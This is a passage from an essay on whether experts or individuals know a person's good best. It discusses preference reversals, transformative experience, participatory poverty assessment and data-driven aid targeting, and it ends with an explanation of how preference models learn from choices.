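The claim that expert knowledge is partly tacit does little by itself to weaken the case for paternalism. A cardiologist relies on tacit skill when she reads a scan, yet her estimate of how long Ruth's father will live is better than Ruth's. The objection that findings depend on their setting is more serious, but some findings hold in many settings and others in few, and researchers can find out which by repeating the experiments elsewhere.

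Festré and Østbye prefer education to nudging, and they take an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Health services send women breast cancer screening appointments with the time already fixed, and tell them that screening cuts deaths from the disease by 20 per cent. In absolute terms, it reduces deaths over ten years from about 5 in 1,000 women to 4. A woman who is told the absolute figures can weigh the benefit against whatever she dislikes about screening. Education therefore respects her local knowledge better than a nudge does. But it also relies on the general finding that screening saves about one woman in 1,000, so if experts had no general knowledge, education would be no safer than a nudge.

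### From the average to one person

One remaining disagreement is whether a finding about a population justifies a judgement about a single person. Suppose that 80 per cent of workers join a pension scheme when their employer makes them choose, and that Ruth, whose employer never asked, has not joined. Inertia is a reasonable guess at the reason, but she may be keeping her money for her father's care, which her employer doesn't know about. Her employer can't tell whether she is an exception from a figure that only shows what most people in her position want.

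How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the planner does with it. If the employer enrols her but lets her leave, she can undo the mistake by filling in a form, though inertia may stop her. An employer that doesn't make everyone choose must set some default, and the statistics are a better basis for it than nothing. Rizzo and Whitman's list is too demanding a test for a policy like this, because not enrolling people by default would fail it too. It is a fairer test of a ban or a mandate, because people the policy doesn't suit can't opt out.

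The other disagreement is whether it is enough for a planner to err less often than the people he overrules. Suppose 300 of 1,000 buyers would choose the wrong car if left alone, and a mandate would leave 200 with the wrong one. If each of the 300 would lose £200 and each of the 200 would lose £600, the mandate reduces the number of mistakes but doubles the total loss, from £60,000 to £120,000. The 200 may also be people who would have chosen well for themselves.

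Sunstein accepts that planners must weigh the harm from people's errors against the drawbacks of correcting them. Rizzo and Whitman reply that nobody knows enough about the whole population to make this comparison. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Sunstein quotes, would not be satisfied even if the comparison favoured correction. He is concerned that people may lose their self-respect as choosers when others steer their choices, even if the others are right about what is good for them.

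## The view that there is often no settled good to be known

Sugden's doubt about underlying preferences also counts against the claim that Ruth knows best. If she has no settled view of how much her career matters compared with her father's company, then part of what an official needs to know doesn't exist yet, and neither of them can discover it. Some psychologists, economists and philosophers think this happens often.

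### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who values one bet more should choose it and ask more for it. But 73 per cent of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 83 per cent never made one. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because students felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the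 others.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment supported this, since varying the amount to win changed people's prices but not their choices, while varying the amount to lose changed only their choices.

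In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money and answered everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least once. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, but on the last round priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet, as at the start, but have 150 fewer points. After the interviewers described trades like these, or just pointed out the inconsistency, nine of the eleven changed some answers. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

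*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled their own money. When players chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81 per cent of the time. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 10 per cent of the time.

The same result could arise with Ruth's free evenings. Suppose her present employer offers her a small rise with a four-day week or a large rise with Saturday work. She might choose the four-day week when she compares the two offers directly. But if he asked what each post was worth to her in pounds, she might start from the salary and put a higher figure on the Saturday post. Her two answers would then be incompatible, so it would be wrong to say that she knows what her time is worth but cannot state it.

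### Whether anything lies underneath

These results fit two explanations. People may have definite values that one of the two tasks distorts, or they may work out a preference only when somebody asks. The casino study ends by suggesting the first explanation, that people's shortcuts "do an injustice" to their underlying values. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* that the second is often correct.

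Economists tried to eliminate the reversals. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, said openly that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals survived, as Collins and James (2015) report. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had more success when people priced the bets in an auction and repeated it five times. This suggests some of the original prices were mistakes that practice in a market can correct, but Ruth can't practise leaving home in this way.

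Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. So if Ruth feels certain on the day she answers, deciding may have produced the certainty. But the return to an earlier level also suggests that something in people's preferences is fairly stable. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take a similar middle position, holding that people cannot know what they want in every situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ruth may be quite sure that she loves her father and enjoys difficult work, and still have no ready answer about this job in this city.

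Many preferences are more settled than that. Nobody who likes money would value a 99 per cent chance of $4 above a 99 per cent chance of $400, however the experimenter asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic got their reversals by pairing bets that were worth nearly the same on average, with each bet better in one respect and worse in another. Hard choices usually involve such trade-offs, but most daily choices do not.

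### The inner rational agent

Some economists accept that people choose inconsistently and try to work out what those people would have preferred if they had reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification, and Sunstein's five questions are one attempt at it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such agent.

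One of their examples comes from an experiment by Kahneman and two colleagues. Students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. As with Ruth's two judgements of the hybrid, the conflict does not show which figure is wrong.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who shares all Joe's feelings but has perfect attention, intelligence and self-control, and knows everything ever published. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better, all things considered. If they don't, he will feel the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by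 following it. If a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner could invent a ranking, but nobody could claim that it had been hidden in Joe all along.

The thought experiment shows that purifiers have assumed, without an argument, that the facts settle the question. It does not prove that the facts ever leave the question open, because it assumes that they do. Infante and colleagues accept that some preferences are settled. People who pay more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing have made a mistake, since they would all rather pay less. The difficulty arises when two considerations conflict and nothing outside the person determines how much each should count.

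*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A planner could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that someone inside Joe already holds it. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but it doesn't obviously settle which ranking the planner should choose, because one with cake on top may fit Joe's other attitudes as well as one with fruit on top.

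### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that even a clear preference may rest on nothing the person could know. The argument in Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, concerns the decision to have a first child:

1. People usually decide by imagining what each life would be like for them and choosing the one that seems better.
2. To do this rationally, they need at least a rough value for each life.
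3. Some experiences are so new that people can find out what they are like only by having them. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room could know everything about the physics of colour and still not know what it is like to see red.
4. Having a first child is one of these experiences.
5. So a childless person cannot rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless on the basis of what she thinks it would be like.

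Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It is also personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, for example by replacing her core preferences. Becoming a parent is often transformative in both ways.

Parents can describe their lives to people without children, but Paul thinks this helps no more than describing Vegemite to someone who has never tasted it. She also rejects rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because these rules still require a value for each outcome. Elizabeth Harman suggests listing the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul replies that the taster would still need to know how intense the delight or disgust would be.

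This reply seems too strong. A man who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know what it is like, but he can learn from people who have had one that it is far worse than a toothache, and how much they would pay to avoid another. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue more generally in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Parents disagree more than kidney patients do, so their testimony leaves a wide range of possible outcomes, but people often make reasonable decisions about uncertain outcomes.

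Paul also reports that in many studies, parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, though she calls the evidence mixed. She finds it bizarre that following the average would mean telling a woman who has always longed for children not to have any. She also doubts that anyone yet has enough evidence to predict how a particular person would fare. But a woman can start from the average and adjust it for what she knows about herself, such as her wishes and how badly she copes with broken sleep. A better reason for caution is that parents and childless people may have differed before the parents had children, so comparing them does not show how either group would have felt in the other life.

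Testimony and averages are less helpful when an experience changes what a person values. Paul notes that someone might expect, given her present preferences, to dislike life with a child, and then like it because the child has changed those preferences. Such changes are not always improvements. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and others more callous. A veteran who has become callous may be content to be so. Even if he could have predicted that contentment perfectly, he would not have known from it whether to judge his later life by his old standards or his new ones.

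The two parts of Paul's argument therefore support different conclusions. The claim that people can't know what parenthood will be like shows only that they are ignorant, perhaps of something definite. The claim that parenthood changes their values gives a reason to think that their preferences may not settle whether parenthood is good for them. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a collaborator, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they learned something they could not have learned otherwise. Such a feeling would support the first claim, but supporting the second would require evidence that the parents' priorities had changed.

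### A good without a preference

One of the two cities could be better for Ruth even if she has no settled preference between them. A hedonist could say that one city is worse for her because she would be lonelier there, and an objective-list theorist could say that the new job is better for her because it would develop her abilities. Hausman also denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and there can be a fact about what is good for someone even when that evidence is missing.

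The problem is most serious for desire theories. If Ruth's good is whatever she would want with full information, and she would still be torn, then there may be no fact about which city is better for her. Objective-list theorists could face a similar gap if nothing settles how much developing her abilities counts against time with her father. The problem is less serious for hedonists, though they still need a way to measure happiness. Infante and colleagues point out that people's ratings of their lives depend partly on what they happen to be thinking about. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies well-being with life satisfaction, but for a hedonist it may only mean that the ratings measure a real quantity badly.

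### Finding an end and settling on one

Suppose Ruth moves, joins a choir, and after two years can't imagine giving it up. She may have discovered that she had always needed something like it. Or she may have come to need a choir by singing in one, in which case she would have become equally attached to a rowing club if a colleague had invited her there first. Hayek called competition a discovery procedure, but it could create new needs as well as reveal existing ones.

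A rough test is whether she would have reached the same end by another route. She probably discovered something about what was good for her if she was miserable in every year without music and better in every year with it. But if her attachment depended on which invitation came first, she probably settled on the choir by living with it.

Settling on a preference can feel like discovering the correct one. The statistician Leonard Savage once preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and his own theory of rational choice forbids this combination as inconsistent. He redescribed all the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, changed his second answer, and felt that he had corrected an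 error. Infante and colleagues think he had only found a third way of putting the question and trusted his reaction to it more. They see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think his new answer was uniquely correct.

The tacit-knowledge view can apply only to ends that people discover. Ruth's need for company already exists and shows in how she fills her weekends, so it makes sense to say that she knows it without being able to state it. If she has not yet formed an end, she has no such knowledge, and her claim to decide must rest on something else. She might say that the life is hers, or that choosing her own ends is part of living well, and these may be better reasons than superior knowledge.

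Sunstein and Thaler argued that a cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and that if customers have no settled preferences, she should choose the arrangement that is best for them. She may have good grounds for putting fruit there, such as its effect on health. But if the customers have no view of their own about cake and fruit, she cannot also claim to be making them better off by their own judgement.

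Mill's advice to try things out is sound whether or not Ruth's good is already settled. A trial year would let her discover a need she already has, or form new ends while she can still leave. If she forms new ends, the trial is less neutral, because a year there may change the standards by which she judges it.

An adviser should also ask Ruth the same question in several ways. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose that planners respect preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and accept the ambiguity that remains. If Ruth would turn down Saturday work however her employer described it, the adviser has learned something about her. But if her answer depends on whether he asks her to choose between options or to put a price on each, he should not pick the answer that suits him and call it what she really wants.

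Sometimes somebody has to decide for a person even when there is no settled good to be known. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor may reasonably revise those answers to make them consistent and act on the result, as long as she does not mistake her revisions for something the patient knew.

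## Participatory assessment: communities defining poverty and well-being themselves

In a participatory assessment, the people concerned define and rank poverty or well-being themselves. People who cannot say what matters to them when a researcher questions them alone may find it easier in a group. Suppose Ruth met a dozen people from her town who also look after a parent. One might describe dreading the telephone, and another might say that her friends stopped inviting her out. Ruth might recognise both experiences, though she had never put either into words. Advocates of participatory assessment agree with Scott that outsiders lack local knowledge, but they are more hopeful that people can put what they know into words than he was about mētis.

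### Chambers's argument

Chambers (1997), in *Whose Reality Counts?*, made the best-known case for this view. Robert Chambers, a British researcher on rural development, thought that many failed projects resulted from domination by people with power. *Poverty and livelihoods* (Chambers, 1995), an earlier paper on the same question, gives roughly this argument:

1. Professionals usually define poverty as low income or low consumption, because they can measure these and compare them between countries.
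2. This definition comes from industrial countries, where poor people live mostly on cash. It fits badly where people also depend on gardens, common land and help from relatives.
3. Professionals come to treat whatever they have measured as the whole of poverty, so they overlook such things as humiliation and the fear of losing one's livelihood.
4. Poor people are "the only experts on their life experiences and priorities", and they can analyse these themselves if outsiders let them.
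5. So outsiders should help poor people do this analysis, and then put those people's priorities first.

Chambers granted that outsiders know more than local people about things that are microscopic, very large or far away. He also expected his own account of poor people's lives to contain errors, because he was not poor and was generalising from scattered evidence.

One of his main examples comes from the economist N. S. Jodha, who asked people in two villages in Rajasthan, in north-west India, how they judged changes in their economic position. They named 38 criteria. Between Jodha's studies of the villages in the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, real income per head fell by more than 5 per cent in 36 households. By the usual definition these households had become poorer, but on average they were better off on 37 of the 38 criteria. The exception was milk, because people now sold more of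 it outside the village.

| Share of the 36 households | Mid-1960s | Early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Adults skip the third meal of the day in the lean summer months | 86% | 20% |
| Women and children wear shoes regularly | 0% | 86% |
| The family lives on a patron's land or yard | 31% | 0% |
| The family sells its crops only through a patron | 86% | 23% |

If families ate more and bought shoes, perhaps their incomes had not fallen, or Jodha's first visits had coincided with unusually good years. The meals and shoes may therefore show only that income is hard to measure. The rows about patrons are stronger evidence for Chambers, since they suggest that villagers valued not depending on a rich man's favour, which even a perfect record of their income would not show.

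Another of his examples closely resembles Ruth's decision. In 1994, people in a Pakistani village compared their sources of income by criteria they had chosen themselves. They did not rank well-paid work in the Gulf first, although outsiders had assumed they would prefer it. The villagers also wanted time at home and the chance to share in their neighbours' joys and sorrows, and work in the Gulf did badly on these social criteria.

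### Sorting the cards

Chambers promoted a family of methods called participatory rural appraisal. In *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (Chambers, 1994), he distinguished it from earlier methods in which outsiders mostly extracted information for their own use. One of the simplest of these methods is wealth ranking, which Guijt (1992), in *A user's note*, and later manuals describe. It usually goes as follows:

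1. Residents name every household in the community, for example by drawing a map and saying who lives where. A facilitator writes each name on a card. If the names come from a census or a health register, the facilitator checks with residents that nobody is missing.
2. Participants sort the cards. In a village of 30 or 40 households they can put them all in order. In a larger place they sort them into piles of households that live about equally well.
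3. The facilitator asks why they have put the cards where they have.
4. Participants name each pile and describe what its households have in common.
5. The facilitator may repeat the exercise with other residents and average the results.

MEAS's *Wellbeing Ranking Analysis* (2017), a tip sheet for agricultural advisers, recommends the method more for finding out how local people see wealth than for measuring it. Many facilitators began by asking only about wealth, but Chambers reports that participants repeatedly insisted on other criteria. Participants in Asia and Africa ranked households low because they could not bury their dead decently, had to accept demeaning work, or were "poor in people", meaning they had nobody to turn to.

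Having people sort the cards before explaining them helps with tacit knowledge, because a woman may be sure that one family is worse off than another and realise why only when someone asks. Researchers similarly drew out the neonatal nurses' cues by asking about particular babies. But people may give plausible reasons that differ from the ones that guided their sorting. They are also judging their neighbours, so the sorting reflects only what others can see. Ruth's neighbours would know about her job and her father's illness but not about her promise to him.

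The facilitator can influence the result too. In World Vision's *Wealth Ranking* (2025), a guide from the aid charity, five or seven residents divide families between two stones, one for the poor and one for the non-poor. The number is odd so that a majority can settle disputes about the criteria. The method is quick, but it imposes two categories on people who might have used four, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell whether three of the seven disagreed.

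Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected more serious criticisms in *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001). In one chapter, the anthropologist David Mosse, who had worked on a farming project in western India, describes how villagers learned what the project could offer and asked for that, and how staff recorded these requests as local needs. In another, Cooke warns that groups may agree on something none of their members wants, because each believes the others want it. For example, Ruth, her sister and their father could keep up a Sunday lunch that none of them wants.

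Local elites may also dominate participatory assessments. In their World Bank report *Localizing Development* (2013), the economists Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory projects and found that participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and were more often men. Their rankings could still be accurate, but they may know little about how a widow at the edge of the village gets through the year.

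### What local definitions added to income

Some of the local knowledge people shared in these exercises was easy for a government to use, and planners could get it just by asking. In a World Bank assessment in Zambia, villagers explained that school fees fell due when food was short, farm work was heaviest and disease was common. They also said that rude health workers kept poor people away from clinics. The Ministry of Health soon started a training programme for its staff.

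The World Bank later combined such assessments in *Voices of the Poor*, a study by Deepa Narayan and colleagues that began to appear in 2000. It covered more than 60,000 people in about 60 countries, including about 20,000 whom researchers interviewed in 23 countries for the study itself. The researchers grouped what people said about a good life under material well-being, bodily health, good relations with others, security, and freedom of choice and action. They chose these headings themselves and decided which of the participants' thousands of remarks to print.

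A later study gave poor people a part in the analysis as well. ATD Fourth World's *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (2019) reports on research that this anti-poverty movement began with the University of Oxford in 2016, involving roughly a thousand people in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in poverty, academics and practitioners such as social workers first met in separate groups to describe poverty. *Unveiling the Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, also by ATD Fourth World, explains that the groups then joined to agree on a list for their country, and members of all the national teams looked for what the lists had in common. Meeting separately first let people in poverty work out their own view before they faced the professionals.

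They agreed on nine dimensions:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Core experience | Disempowerment; suffering in body, mind and heart; struggle and resistance |
| Relations with others | Institutional maltreatment; social maltreatment; unrecognised contributions |
| Lack of resources | Lack of decent work; insufficient and insecure income; material and social deprivation |

Policymakers already knew about the lack of resources, but ATD Fourth World considers the other six dimensions previously hidden or rarely discussed. These six add something even to broader official measures. According to the World Bank (2024), for example, its measure has covered education, health, nutrition and basic services as well as money since 2018. But someone might have enough food and a school nearby, and still have officials treat her with contempt whenever she asks for help.

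Outsiders had already identified some of this, however. According to an account of the project published by MPPN, a network of officials and researchers who measure poverty, an Oxford research centre had named five similar "missing dimensions" in 2007. The participatory study may have done more to get such things measured. France's statistics office later added questions on institutional maltreatment to a national survey, according to the same account.

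In Britain, the charity Turn2us and researchers at Cambridge asked what it means for people in financial hardship to thrive. *A coproduced theory of 'thriving' for people experiencing financial hardship* (Fabian, Alexandrova and Cinamon-Nair, 2021) lists four partners from Turn2us in the working group, which drew on both staff and people who had lived through hardship. The theory was "coproduced" in the sense that these partners helped to write it rather than only supplying data. Turn2us' *Thriving* (2021) presents the theory as a tree. Material needs are the roots, justice is the soil, the trunk and branches are the process by which people grow in their own ways, and the leaves and flowers are the outcomes.

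With so small a working group, the project is weak evidence about what people in hardship across Britain think. But the argument for involving participants does not rely only on the claim that they know more. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian argue that "well-being" both describes and evaluates, so anyone who decides how to measure it makes a value judgement. They argue that scientists have no special authority over such judgements, so the people a policy affects should share in making them. This gives people a claim to be heard even if they know no more about well-being than the researchers do.

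The tree and the nine dimensions are also much more general than the knowledge Chambers praised. To find dimensions six countries shared, the researchers had to leave out whatever mattered in only one of them. An official who read both studies would learn that respect matters to people like Ruth's father, but not that he feels insulted when a nurse talks to Ruth as if he were not in the room.

### When people have got used to hardship

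Tony Beck asked 58 very poor people in three villages in West Bengal whether they valued food or self-respect more. Forty-nine chose self-respect, six chose food, and three valued both equally. One asked, "If I don't have self-respect, will food go into the stomach?" Chambers cites the survey in reply to some economists who think that income is the right measure for the very poor, because people without enough to eat care mostly about food.

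A critic could reply that people who have been hungry all their lives have learned to expect little food. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when poor options have led a person to want only what he or she can get. The economist Amartya Sen used a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, to show how people may underreport hardship. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, though the widows were probably worse off. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who saw nothing wrong with their condition until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. She concluded that governments should not rely on people's existing preferences and should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as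 being able to live in good health.

If a whole village takes a hardship for granted, its residents may not mention it when they define poverty together. This is not a serious problem for Chambers when the hardship is malnutrition, because he accepted that outsiders know more about some physical facts, and a nurse can weigh the women. It is harder to tell whether a woman who says she is content to obey her husband has adapted to a lack of alternatives or values her marriage more than her independence.

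Serene Khader replies in *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders are too quick to see such preferences as signs of a damaged ability to choose. A woman who eats last may know that she is hungry but do it because she depends on her husband's goodwill. She has made a bargain under bad conditions and would drop it if she had a better one. Khader still thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and is one the person would probably give up under better ones. But outsiders can identify these preferences only by talking with the people concerned. This seems the better position, and Nussbaum's example partly supports it, since the women changed their minds through discussion. But it means that one meeting is not enough, because people may need to see other possibilities before they can say what they lack.

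### A trial in 640 Indonesian villages

None of these studies tested local judgement against an outsider's method. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, did so in Indonesia. They worked with the government to give poor households a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. They chose one neighbourhood, with 54 households on average, in each of 640 villages, and assigned each at random to one of three ways of choosing recipients:

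- **Formula.** Officials recorded 49 facts about every household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike. A formula then predicted how much the household consumed per person. On average, such formulas accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in consumption.
- **Residents.** A facilitator hung a string across a room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best off. He held up two names and asked which household was better off, then placed each further card where residents thought it belonged. Those nearest the poor end got the money.
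- **Mix.** Residents did the same ranking, but officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom, and the formula decided which of them to pay.

Before any of this, a separate team surveyed how much a sample of households consumed. Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household consuming less than about $2 per person a day got no payment, or one consuming more got it. The table gives the average for the formula and adds the estimated differences for the other two methods.

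| | Formula | Residents | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Cost per village, before counting residents' time | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The formula was slightly better at finding people with low consumption, though the difference was only marginally significant. Most of its advantage came from households close to the poverty line, and residents did at least as well at finding the very poorest. All three methods were quite inaccurate, and even the formula left out 52 per cent of the poor. Alatas and colleagues calculated that for a typical programme, the choice of method would not significantly affect the national poverty rate.

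Residents were much happier when they had done the ranking, but that does not prove their list was better. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only a handful of local leaders could attend, and people there were just as satisfied as where everyone was welcome. Residents may have liked knowing that the decision was local. They also wanted to change fewer names on the list, so they probably approved of the choices too.

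Local leaders did not steer the money to their families. Meetings of leaders produced no more errors than open meetings. When residents decided, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be paid than under the formula. But a $3 payment gave leaders little incentive to favour their families, and Alatas and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate the process over time. The economist Carly Trachtman describes the evidence from other programmes as mixed. In Malawi, for example, elites captured some benefits, but this did not make the choice of recipients less accurate.

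Tiredness explains some of the errors. Ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and residents were about 6 percentage points less likely to make an error on the first household they placed than on the last, though the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that residents had a different idea of poverty. Alatas and colleagues privately asked people to rank other households in their neighbourhood and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They then used rank correlations to measure how closely each method's list matched these answers.

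| Compared with | Formula | Residents | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to well-being. Residents' rankings agreed better than the formula did with how people saw their own position, though the agreement was still far from close.

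Alatas and colleagues also compared households with the same consumption to work out what else residents were taking into account. Neighbours ranked widows about 10 percentile points poorer than others who consumed the same amount. They also ranked people with little schooling as poorer, and large families as richer, perhaps because people who live together can share costs. Households with relatives among the leaders were ranked richer, probably because they could expect help in a crisis. Residents seem to have judged how secure a household was and how much it could earn, as well as what it consumed. Their rankings contained information about consumption that the formula lacked, so these differences were not just the result of guessing consumption badly.

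The analysis also partly answers the worry that people invent their reasons. It infers their criteria from how they ranked households, not from the reasons they gave. But planners can use these criteria too. Officials who learn that villagers count widows as poorer can give widowhood a larger weight in the formula, and need not hold a meeting every year.

### What neighbours know about a bad month

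Supporters of community ranking often argue that neighbours notice sudden misfortunes. If a man falls ill and cannot work, his family may be short of food while still owning a large house, and a formula that counts rooms will miss this. Trachtman, in *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, notes that researchers often assume everybody in a small village knows when a family falls on hard times.

In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) tested whether people in Central Java keep up with temporary changes in their neighbours' circumstances. Members of 300 families ranked others in their community by consumption, neediness and assets (FKP Indonesia seminar series, 2022). A bad harvest changes what a family consumes much faster than what it owns, so if neighbours keep up with such events, their rankings should follow temporary changes better than a list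 of assets would. Trachtman and colleagues found little evidence that the rankings did so.

The larger Indonesian trial had a similar result. Among households with equal consumption, those that had recently had an income shock rated themselves slightly poorer, but their neighbours ranked them no lower. The difference is only about one percentile point, but Mill would have expected it, since people know of their own troubles before anyone else does. A community's knowledge seems to consist largely of lasting facts, such as who is a widow and who has rich relatives, which planners can collect more easily than news of a recent illness.

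Programs can also use what people know about themselves by letting them apply. In a later Indonesian trial, Alatas and colleagues compared the formula with self-targeting, in which people who consider themselves poor apply and officials check their claims. Self-targeting reached poorer recipients than the formula and cost less to run. Applicants only have to decide whether the money is worth the trouble of applying, without having to explain what a bad month is like.

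### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

Planners can also try to find poor people without asking them or their neighbours. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government sent cash to poor people through their mobile phones. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues trained a model to predict consumption from phone records, and the programme used it to choose recipients in the poorest rural districts. In *Nature* in 2022, they reported that the model wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a register of every household, which Togo did not have.

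Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, added residents' judgements to the comparison. In Bangladesh, they obtained records from all the major phone companies, surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households and had communities rank those households by wealth. They needed to choose the poorest 22,000 of 106,000 households for payments of $300 each. A formula based on household surveys, like Indonesia's, was the most accurate method. Phone records were better value when a programme had to screen very large numbers of people, because visiting every home is expensive. According to the abstract, using phone records would lead to higher overall welfare for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

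These models predict consumption, not life satisfaction. If consumption is also the standard of accuracy, ranking a widow below a neighbour with the same consumption does not make residents' rankings count as more accurate, even if the widow would agree with them. The Bangladeshi result is therefore better evidence about how to find people who consume little than about who understands poverty best. Programmers could instead train a phone model on residents' own rankings, but they would have to ask residents for those rankings first, and again as people's circumstances and ideas of poverty changed.

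## The case that a model trained on personal data could hold tacit knowledge of a person's good

The model that chose aid recipients in Togo learned to predict consumption from phone records, although nobody had written down what a poor person's calls look like. A model might learn about a person's good in the same way. If Ruth cannot state what she knows, a planner who depends on forms will never get it. But she shows much of it in what she does, and a model can learn from examples without a stated rule.

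Polanyi's view supports this argument, since he held that a skill nobody can specify in detail still passes from master to apprentice by example. Tacit knowledge can therefore be learned from people who cannot put it into words. Polanyi's standard example was recognising a face, which computers can now do too. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a webcam system whose engineers never had to explain how to recognise anyone. The system turns each face into a list of numbers nobody can interpret and matches it against stored lists.

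*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) suggests why training might succeed where rules failed. Engineers spent decades trying to turn experts' knowledge into if-then rules. The paper argues that they failed because separate rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. That seems too strong, since enough rules can approximate a smooth relationship as closely as needed. But the number of rules required grows very fast with the number of cues. If Ruth judges her father's voice by ten cues, each with ten grades, a complete rulebook would need ten billion entries. Whichever explanation is right, a trained model does not need anyone to write such a rulebook.

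A model trained on personal data challenges Hayek and Scott more seriously than Lange's computer did, because it would estimate people's preferences from what they do. Lange's computer would have needed someone to supply those preferences.

### How a model learns a preference

A preference model is a statistical model that uses past choices or ratings to predict what a person or group will prefer. The basic version gives each option a score, u, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

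P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two scores are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is 1/2. If A's score is 1.1 higher, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the probability is 1/1.33, or about 0.75.

Training runs this calculation backwards, from choices to scores. Suppose Ruth's employer has offered her overtime on 40 evenings and she has chosen the free evening 30 times. The scores that best fit her choices differ by the natural logarithm of 30/10, which is about 1.1. The model can now predict how she will choose, even though she has never said how much money a free evening is worth to her. To cover offers she has never had, a developer can make the score depend on factors such as the pay, the day of the week and her father's health. A neural network can then learn from the examples how to combine these factors.

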